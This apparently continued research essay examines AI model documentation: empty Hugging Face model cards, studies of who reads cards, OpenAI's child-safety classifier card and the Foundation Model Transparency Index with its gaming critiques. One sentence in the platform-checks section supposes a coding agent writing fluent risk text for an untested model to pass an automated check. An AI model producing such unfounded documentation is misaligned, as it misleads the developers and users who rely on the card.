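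Poor cards also have more ordinary explanations. Many people who publish on Hugging Face are students or hobbyists, who would not be expected to write a risk assessment for a class project. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* says that a complete card needs input from a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", someone skilled at analysing how technology and society interact, and a hobbyist would have to fill all three roles. This must account for many of the empty cards, but popular models have poor cards too. Bhat and colleagues drew their 50 Hugging Face cards from the 370 models with more than 5,000 downloads a month, and only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias. On average, these cards were no more informative than the GitHub pages that never mentioned model cards, so the label alone seems to have made little difference.

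Another explanation is that most models are modified versions of other models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced these relationships among 1.86 million models on the site. On average, a derivative's card was about half as long as its parent model's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives' cards included phrases such as "automatically generated". A short card can be sensible if it points to a thorough card for the parent model. A fine-tuned language model may well inherit its parent's biases, and copying the parent's warning is better than having none. But further training can remove safeguards or introduce new faults, which a copied section will not cover.

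Lack of time might explain why a model card has no test results for different groups of people, but not why it fails to say what the model is for. For an experiment on downloads, a Hugging Face employee wrote 42 detailed cards, averaging nearly 600 words, in about 40 minutes each. A developer who knows the model could presumably state its intended uses at least as quickly. But *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) points out that safety evaluations and records of where data came from can require dedicated teams.

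The explanation that accounts for the most evidence is that developers gain little from candour. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models with the least downloaded four-fifths. The popular models had longer cards, with more code examples and more links to code and research papers. Successful developers may simply put more effort into documentation, but the pattern is also consistent with users rewarding cards that help them run a model. Safety information does not appear to bring a similar reward. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found no meaningful association between downloads and coverage of safety and governance among the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. Coverage varied more with the developer. Meta's and Google's cards covered these subjects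 more heavily than those for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Many developers will leave the section on weaknesses blank, without intending to deceive, if they have no incentive to fill it in. They are more likely to complete the document as a formality when someone important expects it. In Bhat and colleagues' audit, companies, which have reputations to protect, supplied more of the requested information than Hugging Face users did, but their discussions of ethics were often shallow.

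### Prompting developers while they work

Bhat and colleagues thought developers treated documentation as an afterthought, so they built DocML to make it part of the development process. The tool runs inside JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write code and notes side by side. It displays the sections of a model card next to the code, explains each section when the user points at its title, and links to good examples. It can connect a passage in the card to the code it describes. When the user exports the card, DocML lists any sections that are still empty.

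To test the tool, they recruited 16 people who had all shared a machine learning model before, and randomly selected half of them to use it. Everyone received the same code and a poor model card that was deliberately inconsistent with the code in three places. In the first task, participants chose between two models and completed the documentation. In the second, they developed a new model and updated the card. Each task took about 20 minutes.

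Three of the eight participants with DocML added a section on ethical considerations, while none of the eight without it did. All three wrote something concrete, such as noting that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs. But because of a technical fault, one of the three had no access to DocML until the end of the second task. The numbers are also very small, so the difference could be due to chance. If three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, random assignment would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. Without the participant affected by the fault, the chance is one in five.

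DocML did not make the cards more accurate. Participants who had it corrected nine of a possible 24 inconsistencies, and those without it corrected ten. It did help people find the code that a section described, and most used it to keep the card and their notes consistent. Bhat and colleagues acknowledged that a one-hour laboratory session, in which they had just told everyone about model cards, could not show how prompts would work over months of ordinary work. They also measured only what people wrote and how they wrote it, so the study does not show whether someone who notes that a model uses race will then build a different model.

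### What newer studies add

Recent studies found better documentation among prominent models than counts of the whole site did. Of the 500 models in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 498 had a card and 376 included some safety information. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65 per cent mentioned safety evaluation and about 60 per cent mentioned bias, though often superficially.

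The imbalance that Liang and colleagues found in 2022 persists even in these better cards. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with 43 requirements drawn mainly from AI ethics guidelines. Five cards were for models whose documentation earlier researchers had praised, and five were for models then trending on the site. All ten explained the quality of the data, training or results, but they covered fairness, explainability and users' autonomy much less.

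Some of the worst figures may be due to the measuring software. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to convert public information about 97,940 models into standard inventories. Nearly every inventory had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions (0.22 per cent) contained more than a placeholder. The placeholders would be evidence of ritual compliance only if developers had typed them. The software also found no statement of intended use for any of the models, which is not credible because Bhat and colleagues found such statements in more than half of the documents they read. Erfan and colleagues accept that the software's extraction method may have affected their results.

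Keyword searches have a similar weakness. Mamirov and colleagues found information about how to use a model under 97 different headings, so a search for the standard ones will miss some developers who provided it. This makes small differences between studies hard to interpret. It does not affect the count of 52,983 untouched templates, which Rao and colleagues identified by their content.

### Licences, usage policies and platform checks

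*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposes linking the card to the licence and usage policy to make selective disclosure harder. It would do this by revising Apache 2.0, the most widely used licence for open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download). The model card would replace the copyright notice, and a policy listing forbidden uses would be part of the licence. A developer that prohibited medical use in the policy but listed no medical limitations in the card would then be expected to explain the mismatch. The paper also proposes that the card record which other models influenced the model, and that it describe how the model failed under realistic misuse instead of warning generally that it "may generate harmful content".

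Few developers have the documents this comparison requires. Of the 500 models, 425 had an explicit licence but only 106 had a usage policy. About 61 per cent used permissive licences, which leave little or no room to restrict how people use the model. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, so a policy like this may have no legal force.

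Even binding terms can disappear when people modify and republish a model. Laufer and colleagues examined about 320,000 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that the licence changed in 15 per cent of them, usually to a less restrictive one. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on its terms. Yet derivatives that changed the licence most often used Apache or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions. Developers who disregard a licence are unlikely to take more care over a model card.

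Hugging Face has more practical power, because it controls what appears on its site. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* recommends that it make users acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, give well-documented models more prominence, and remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. An automatic check for blank templates would take few resources, and in July 2024 it would have flagged more than four-fifths of the risk sections on the site.

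Power's work suggests that developers would respond to a check of that kind by writing something in every section, which now takes almost no effort. In its *Model(s) Release Checklist*, Hugging Face invites developers to let a coding agent, an AI program that carries out software tasks, handle the upload and the model card. An agent with access to the training records might fill in the technical sections more accurately than a hurried person would. But it could also write a fluent paragraph about the risks of a model that nobody has tested, and an automatic check for empty sections would accept it.

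To verify a model card's claims, someone would have to run the model and compare the results with the card. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models, which they can download, but such tests would reveal little about the training data.

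## Who reads model cards: an experiment with 42 models and studies of readers

Model cards can change the market only if buyers read them, but there is much less evidence about readers than about what the cards contain. Most studies of readers have involved between 8 and 30 people. The main attempt to measure how cards affect users' behaviour tracked downloads, which are hard to interpret.

### Adding cards to popular models

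In November 2022, Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 models on Hugging Face to see whether downloads would rise. They chose the models from the 5,000 most downloaded. All 42 dated from 2021 or 2022 and had no card or one of at most 100 words. The researchers uploaded 26 of the cards in the week of 7 November and the other 16 a week later. For comparison, they randomly sampled 92 models that met the same conditions and left their pages unchanged.

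They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each upload. To stop the most popular models from dominating the results, they divided each model's weekly downloads by its own average from before the upload.

Downloads can change for reasons unrelated to cards, such as a holiday. Liang and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that received cards:

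effect of the cards = (after − before, for models with new cards) − (after − before, for the comparison models)

If downloads rose by 10 per cent for models with new cards and by 4 per cent for the others, the method would attribute 6 percentage points of the rise to the cards. The researchers estimated the effect with a regression that treats a model's downloads as the sum of a starting level, a fixed gap between the two groups, a change over time that both groups share, and an extra change for models with new cards. The extra change is the estimated effect. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same proportion without the new cards. This is plausible for models of similar age and popularity, though nobody can observe what would have happened.

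| Upload | Models given cards | Change in their weekly downloads (95% confidence interval) | Change in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 November | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% (+0.5% to +4.4%) |
| Week of 14 November | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change |

In the first batch, models with new cards did no better than the comparison group. In the second, they did much better. If cards had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. But 16 models are too few to estimate the increase precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to nearly a half.

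Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden the effect in the first batch, because fewer people would have been choosing models. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it does not easily explain why only one batch showed an effect. They also acknowledge that the sample was small. They did not publish a combined estimate for the 42 models, but weighting the two batches by size gives an increase of about 12 per cent, nearly all of it from the second batch. If the cards had no effect, at least one of the two batches would show a result this strong only about one time in fifty. This is some evidence that the cards helped, though a third batch would have been more informative than any further analysis of the first two.

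The experiment became less prominent when the study went through peer review. The abstract of the first version reported that adding cards was "moderately correlated" with more downloads. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, moves the experiment from the abstract to the supplementary material. It still describes the effect as moderate. It also lists two authors' jobs at Hugging Face as competing interests, whereas the first version named their employer but declared no conflict.

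### What a download can show

Even a firm result would be weak evidence that people read the cards. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, and software makes many of those requests automatically. A card might raise the count by making a model easier to find through a search engine, by offering code to copy, or by reassuring some users simply because it exists. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because each model received a whole card. Adding only a limitations section to some models and only sample code to others would have been more informative.

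Downloads may even fall when a card serves accountability. If someone learns from a card that a model handles long texts badly and picks another, they have used the card as Mitchell and colleagues intended, and the model has lost a download. An increase in downloads is therefore better evidence that cards work as advertising than that they work as warnings.

Page views would measure reading more directly, but they would overstate it because the card appears automatically when someone opens a model's page. Data on how far people scroll, and whether they then leave without downloading the model, would be better still. Liang and colleagues reported none of these figures.

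### What people who work with models look for

Hugging Face's *User Studies* (2022) asked eight people, including two machine learning engineers, a lawyer, a policy manager and an executive assistant, what they wanted from model cards. Three wanted to know a model's task or subject area, two how it was trained, and two wanted code showing how to use it. Bias, limitations and the licence also came up.

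On average, the respondents ranked the section on bias, risks and limitations second among the sections they would read first. However, their rankings closely followed the order in which the survey listed the sections, so some of them may have just copied that order. Respondents also considered risks and limitations among the hardest sections to write, which may help explain why so many developers leave them blank.

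Practitioners who can reach a model's developers often skim the documentation and then ask them questions. Winecoff and Bogen found studies in which AI practitioners looked at documents only briefly before arranging a meeting, and in which user interface designers preferred to talk to the data scientists directly. This is a sensible way to use a card, because a quick look tells people what to ask. But a company that builds a product on somebody else's model usually can't arrange such a meeting, so it depends more on the card than the developer's own colleagues do and has less chance of filling the gaps.

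Readers with different expertise also look for different things. When one group of researchers was developing a documentation format for healthcare data, the machine learning experts cared most about what the dataset contained. The healthcare experts wanted to know how patients had received their diagnoses, where the data came from and whether staff had calibrated the equipment. Winecoff and Bogen conclude that separate documents may serve these different readers better, though they require more resources to maintain.

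Another study they describe tested whether documentation helps people notice ethical problems. Twenty-three practitioners received a scenario and a dataset, and some also received documentation for the dataset. Those with the documentation were more likely to raise ethical problems unprompted. Many of the others recognised the problems once the researcher pressed them, and participants in both groups struggled to decide how to respond to the problems. The documentation seems to have helped participants notice problems but given them little help in solving them.

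For *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners at AI platform companies, large technology companies and consulting firms. Nine had used public templates such as model cards. One participant thought that most clients were "the kind of people who call tech support before reading docs". The same person worried that too much detail would produce a wall of text that nobody would read, while too little would leave a model's limits unexplored. Some clients asked for thorough documentation, and others told consultants not to prioritise it. Several people who wrote documentation did not know who their readers were, so they found it hard to judge how much to include.

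Some companies made sure someone read the documentation by requiring it before a launch review or organising meetings around it. An employee of a large technology company told Chang and Custis that people wrote more carefully when colleagues from other teams might have follow-up questions. The prospect of questions can evidently improve a document even when the questioner cannot punish anyone, although this evidence comes from internal documents read by colleagues.

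### Readers without machine learning training

Many people now use models in their work without having studied machine learning. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) studied how to document language models for such readers. They consulted ten experts in machine learning, language technology or ethics, and 20 analysts without formal training in the field. Only six of the ten experts already knew about model cards.

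The experts thought aloud as they explored several kinds of documentation for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. One said the standard card resembled a summary of an academic paper. Another called it "fantastic" for an engineer but was unsure it would meet a client's needs. Terms such as precision (the share of a model's positive results that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds) would confuse people without a technical background. Definitions alone would not solve this, because such readers may not know which questions to ask. Several experts wanted the card to point readers towards the groups worth examining and explain why a result mattered.

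Crisan and colleagues then built a card that let readers experiment with the model, such as by entering their own sentences, and tested it with the analysts. They concluded that carefully designed interaction helped analysts understand and question a model, and that plain language, visual cues and warnings made the rest of the card more accessible. They wanted documentation to encourage "productive skepticism" because people tend to trust automated systems too readily.

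However, interactive cards did not appeal to everyone. Hugging Face showed its eight respondents an interactive card by Nazneen Rajani, who had also worked on Crisan and colleagues' study and on the experiment with 42 models. A few really liked it, but most found it overwhelming, and several suggested offering it as an extra for advanced readers. The respondents described an ordinary card for DistilGPT2, a small language model, as concise, complete and readable. The setting may explain some of the difference, since Crisan and colleagues interviewed people while they explored the cards, and someone alone with an unfamiliar page can more easily give up.

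In one study that Winecoff and Bogen review, non-technical practitioners used documentation to assess a model's risks, and a significant proportion could not correctly identify what the model was for. Simpler explanations of accuracy figures did not always help. The practitioners whom Winecoff and Bogen consulted feared that readers would mistake a description of tests and safeguards for a guarantee of safety, in which case a company could mislead the public even with an accurate safety section.

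### Officials and journalists

Policy staff tend to care more about who produced a result than how it was produced. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff between February and April 2026. The paper gives the number of interviews as both 10 and 12, but its table lists 12 people. Five had policy roles, three of them in evaluation at government agencies. All five wanted to know whether a result came from the model's developer or from an independent party. They also wanted clear conclusions, because they have little time to piece together technical details. The technical evaluators were more concerned with knowing the settings they would need to reproduce a test.

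Reuel and colleagues built a website that presents the same test results differently to these two groups. Researchers see exactly which settings are missing, while other readers see a plain statement such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A short summary explains what each test measures, its main caveat and its intended use. One policy participant said that the time saved was "huge". That is promising, but Reuel and colleagues recruited participants through their own networks and asked them about a tool the team had built. They have not yet run systematic usability tests, so it is unclear whether officials who use the site understand models better or make better decisions.

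Busy readers also face very long documents. For *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards containing about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, roughly 50 times the length of the cards in the Hugging Face experiment. At 240 words a minute, an average system card takes a little over two hours to read, and the whole collection about 33 hours. Someone who read it all would still struggle to compare the models, because companies run different tests, or run the same test under different conditions.

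Many people therefore probably learn about system cards from someone else. Campsie and colleagues point to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes analyses of model and system cards that are often as long as a book. A critical reader like him can do part of a forum's work but cannot make the company reply. Readers who rely on the analysis must also trust that its author read the card carefully.

Neither study reports how many officials or journalists open system cards, how much they read or how often a card affects a decision. Claims about system cards' influence on policy therefore have to rely on individual examples.

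Readership figures for other disclosures are low. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), by Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (2017), by Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, found that investors requested the average listed American company's annual report only about 28 times immediately after its release. But a document can matter even with very few readers if those readers have influence. Unlike a shopper who reads a licence and quietly goes elsewhere, an analyst can persuade clients to sell a company's shares, and a journalist can publicise one sentence from a 200-page report.

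### A card for child safety teams

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card with unusually well-defined readers. The card describes a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Many platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but this method cannot identify new ones. A classifier estimates whether a new image is likely to show abuse. Child safety teams at technology companies, charities and government agencies use such estimates to block uploads and decide which cases to investigate first.

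Until then, child safety teams had to choose classifiers with very little information. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* attributes this to a lack of competition. Developers of general-purpose models competed for users who wanted reliable information, but child safety teams had very few suppliers to choose from.

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the new one would flag 48 per cent fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 showed abuse, the new one would flag about 520 and find roughly the same 200, so the share of correct flags would rise from 20 to about 38 per cent. Staff would also view 480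 fewer images, which matters for their mental health.

OpenAI also gave results from companies that had tried the classifier early. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. SafetyKit found that it detected 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the companies' results.

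The most troubling result that Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* is that the classifier's main signal detected 61.3 per cent of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups. They caution that the practical consequences depend on how closely the test images resemble real cases, and note that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance.

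A child safety team can use these figures to choose the score at which the classifier flags an image, knowing roughly how many false alarms it must accept to find more abuse. A team with spare reviewers might set a low threshold, while a smaller one might review only the most likely cases and use other methods to catch the rest. The racial gap gives every team a reason not to treat an unflagged image as safe, and it gives OpenAI and its data suppliers a specific fault to correct. Rodriguez and colleagues wrote eight days after the card came out, so they could describe the decisions the card makes possible but not whether teams have made better ones.

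The five, who include Margaret Mitchell, the leader of the original model card proposal, credit OpenAI with disclosing the gap and expect the company to investigate its causes and show improvement. They acknowledge that fear of criticism or legal liability discourages such disclosure. Since other suppliers publish no cards, a buyer cannot tell whether a rival's classifier treats Black children better. A buyer who assumes it does would penalise OpenAI for publishing the figure.

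The figures are harder to check than those for Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. OpenAI trained and tested the new classifier with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit, using restricted data from past cases. Outsiders cannot assemble their own test set, because possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in most countries. But users can check some of the results. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), approved organisations can use the classifier for free if they have a way to review flagged content and report it to the center. ROOST offers free software for both tasks.

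As reviewers confirm or reject the classifier's flags, each organisation learns how often those flags are correct. It learns how many abusive images the classifier missed only if staff also examine unflagged images. The racial gap is a difference in missed images, so it is among the hardest results for a user to check.

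## What companies leave out: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

A single model card gives little sign of what its developer left out. To find the gaps, a reader needs a list of what the company could have published and has to check for each item. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) lists 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what developers of foundation models make public. They cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use after release.

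### How the scoring works

For the 2023 edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to submit a report addressing every indicator. The finished reports would be public, so companies could include facts they had never published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) combined the two methods. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from websites, model cards and papers.

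Two researchers score each indicator separately and discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they agreed on 89 per cent of 1,300 decisions. Each company then sees its draft scores and can dispute them or disclose more. That stage raised the 2025 scores by nearly 10 points on average.

To earn the point for one indicator, a developer must disclose the type and amount of the main hardware used for the final training run. For Llama 2, Meta disclosed both, naming 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4, it reported 7.38 million hours of computation on H100 chips, which gives the type but not the number, since 10,000 chips running for a month and 30,000 running for ten days would both produce roughly that total. Meta got no point, although the total hours are probably more useful than a chip count for estimating what the training cost.

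AI21 Labs described its hardware less precisely in 2025 than in 2024 but kept its point for hardware, because the scoring is yes-or-no. In 2024 it listed 768 chips of one type and 2,048 of another. In 2025 it reported about 1,500 chips of three types, with a rough split between the two manufacturers.

### Three editions and a misleading fall

The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. The table gives the scores of the 13 companies in the latest edition.

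| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
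| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Researchers |

Most of the 17-point fall in the average score reflects a change in which companies the researchers scored, rather than greater secrecy across the industry. The five developers that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63, and the four that joined in 2025 averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell only from about 55 to 49.

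Even that smaller fall may be partly due to how the researchers gathered evidence. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers started with public information for those two companies. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years averaged 56 in 2024 and 54 in 2025. Some individual scores changed much more, with Meta losing 29 points and IBM gaining 31.

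The indicators also changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the other 36 from earlier ones, making several stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. The index scores each company on one flagship model, and those models differ as well. Mistral's was open-weight in 2024 and closed in 2025, which accounts for some of its 37-point drop.

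### Facts that companies stopped publishing

Comparing what the same company disclosed about the same subject in different years gives better evidence of a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that training its Jurassic-2 model took 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 1.2 trillion tokens of data. For its next flagship model, Jamba 1.6, it published none of these figures and referred readers to its cloud suppliers' sustainability programmes. AI21 Labs did not retract the Jurassic-2 figures, but anyone choosing a model in 2025 would have wanted figures for Jamba 1.6.

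OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of computing power for GPT-4 but did not name a supplier for o3. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI explained how it used human reviewers and software to detect misuse, and how it warned, suspended or banned offenders. Wan and colleagues found little on this in the o3 card beyond a statement that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may break the rules. In its technical report on Llama 2, Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent. It published no technical report for Llama 4 and no similar list elsewhere.

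Readers lost this information, and new scoring rules cannot explain the losses. But Wan and colleagues do not count how many facts disappeared across the industry, so their examples cannot show how large the decline was.

### What most companies omit

What companies leave out has changed less than their average score. In 2025, companies earned 69 per cent of the available points for their acceptable use policies, but 15 per cent for describing the properties of their training data, 26 per cent for computing power and 25 per cent for data on how people use their models. The 2023 edition used different questions but had similar results, with companies earning 20 per cent for data, 17 per cent for computing power and 11 per cent for the effects of their models after release.

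Companies were also more willing to report strengths than weaknesses, as developers on Hugging Face had been. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

Companies have an obvious legal motive to stay silent about their training data. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and a company that describes its data in detail may help the next claimant. Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic gave the same statement for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific answers, arguing that figures for computing power, combined with a model's size and architecture, could reveal its methods to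 competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer the model.

Other omissions have more ordinary causes. Some developers rent their computers and do not know how much energy they used. Since 2025, such a company can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that has the figure. In large companies, lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives may all have to approve a disclosure, which Bommasani and colleagues found to be a serious obstacle in itself.

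IBM nevertheless earned all 34 points for disclosures about how it built its model. It reported, for example, that Granite cost $10 million in total, including $4 million for data processing. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of those 34 points. Wan and colleagues conclude from differences like these that disclosure depends mainly on a company's priorities, because companies are currently neither forced to disclose nor prevented from disclosing.

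That conclusion is only partly convincing, because some companies have more to lose from disclosure than others. Writer, the only other company to publish a total cost, reported $7–8 million, and the most capable models cost far more. Wan and colleagues note that developers were most secretive about the models that, by outside estimates, used the most computing power. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions, but it doesn't show that OpenAI or Google could do so without losing more than IBM did.

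Scores also vary widely among companies that release their models' weights. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 80, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged about 30.

### What companies disclosed for the index

In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Because much of this information appeared in reports the researchers had requested, the index almost certainly caused some of the disclosure. AI21 Labs released its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process. The German company Aleph Alpha disclosed that it employed all its data workers directly, in Germany and under German labour law.

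Some companies disclosed very little new information. OpenAI added only that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting machine-generated text because the tool was not accurate enough, and OpenAI's score rose by one point.

A company earns points on the index for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is good. Bommasani and colleagues illustrated this in the 2023 edition with the indicator on wages. A company that disclosed paying its data workers one cent an hour would get the point, while one that paid $20 an hour without disclosing it would not.

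The scoring procedure also does not include a check that the disclosures are true. In 2024, Writer reported that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, for a total of 910,000 chip-hours. Those chips running for that long would come to about 1.8 million chip-hours, twice the reported total. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the chips spending half the time on other work, but Bommasani and colleagues repeat the figures as an example of new disclosure without commenting on the difference. In 2025, Wan and colleagues scored IBM's Granite 3.3, but the risk results they quote from IBM's report that year are for Granite 3.0.

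### Gaming and transparency-washing

Transparency-washing means using openness about some matters to look responsible and deflect scrutiny or regulation. Days after the first edition, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that the index gave companies "a rubric for engaging in transparency-washing" (the wording is from the version published by EleutherAI, an open research group). A rich company could raise its score by hiring people to write something about every indicator, even if its practices stayed the same and the documents helped nobody.

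The critics' best example was GPT-4. OpenAI had openly declined to describe the model's architecture, size, hardware, training data or training method, yet GPT-4 earned half the points for training methods and for basic facts about the model, and 48 out of 100 overall. They also complained that releasing a model's weights and training data was worth only three points, even though it lets outsiders check many claims.

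The critics declared an interest in the outcome. All of them had worked on BLOOMZ, an openly released model that the index scored, or belonged to institutions that had. They rescored it themselves and gave it 85 per cent, partly because they thought that questions about customers and terms of service made no sense for a research project. The index's creators replied that releasing weights earned points on six indicators. The critics found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned points on five of those six.

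Bommasani and colleagues had already acknowledged much of the general problem in 2023. They admitted that they usually rounded half-points up, and that a company could earn points by stating that it did not share certain information. They warned that companies might use openness to avoid regulation, advised people to read the scores alongside other measures, and told policymakers that disclosure could not replace changes in what companies do. They argued that outsiders still need the information before they can judge a company's conduct.

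The 2025 edition addresses some of the criticism. Under the stricter rules, OpenAI earned no points for basic information about o3. But companies can also learn from a detailed questionnaire how to score well. Wan and colleagues supplied sample answers for the first time, and nearly all of IBM's disclosures followed the samples' format. A shared format makes companies easier to compare, and IBM did provide actual numbers, but a high score now partly reflects skill at filling in the form. The Stanford centre that runs the index discloses partnerships with IBM and Google and says they did not affect the results.

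### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing card

A company can also withhold information until it matters less. The 2025 index partly accounts for this by awarding the point for risk evaluations only if the company publishes them when it releases the model. Google did not earn that point for Gemini 2.5.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with benchmark results but no model card, and within days made it free to all users of its Gemini app. The company said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April. Critics complained that the card gave little detail about tests for dangerous capabilities.

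Critics accused Google of breaking its promises. In July 2023, Google and six other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public releases. In Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they assess and manage severe risks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

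Neither promise set a deadline for reporting on a particular model, so Google could argue that a late card still counted. Its claim that the release was experimental is harder to accept. In its report for the index, Google described a cautious sequence of internal testing, then access for trusted outsiders, then release to "a small portion of our user base". A free release to all users of the app does not resemble those early stages. People were already relying on the model during the weeks when a card would have been most useful to them.

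The promises gave nobody the power to penalise Google, so it faced only bad publicity and the parliamentarians' letter. This criticism may have led Google to publish the card sooner, but the company had already said it would publish one.

Outside scoring has had some success with another White House promise, to protect model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues cite a study that found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that made this promise had published nothing about how they protected their weights. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their security measures, some for the first time because the index's researchers had asked.

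### Whether readers penalised silence

If buyers treated nondisclosure as a bad sign, secretive companies should have lost business. No edition of the index measures whether they did. OpenAI scored 35 in the 2025 edition, yet it was the world's most valuable private company when that edition came out. Anthropic scored 46 and was among the fastest-growing technology companies in history. It is hard to see much of a penalty in these figures, though customers may have liked the products enough to overlook the gaps.

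Business customers seem to care more about transparency than consumers do. The three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build on a model. Some companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part in 2024 because customers had asked about transparency. But large customers can get answers privately, and some developers said they told their customers much more than they could tell the public. Pressure from these customers may therefore do little to inform the public.

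In 2025, the researchers scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle, with scores between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. They know of no evidence that the forum coordinated the disclosures. Similar resources may also explain some of the similarity, since large companies have the staff to write usage and privacy policies, which earn many of the points for what happens after release. Wan and colleagues' explanation does not fit xAI, which tied for last.

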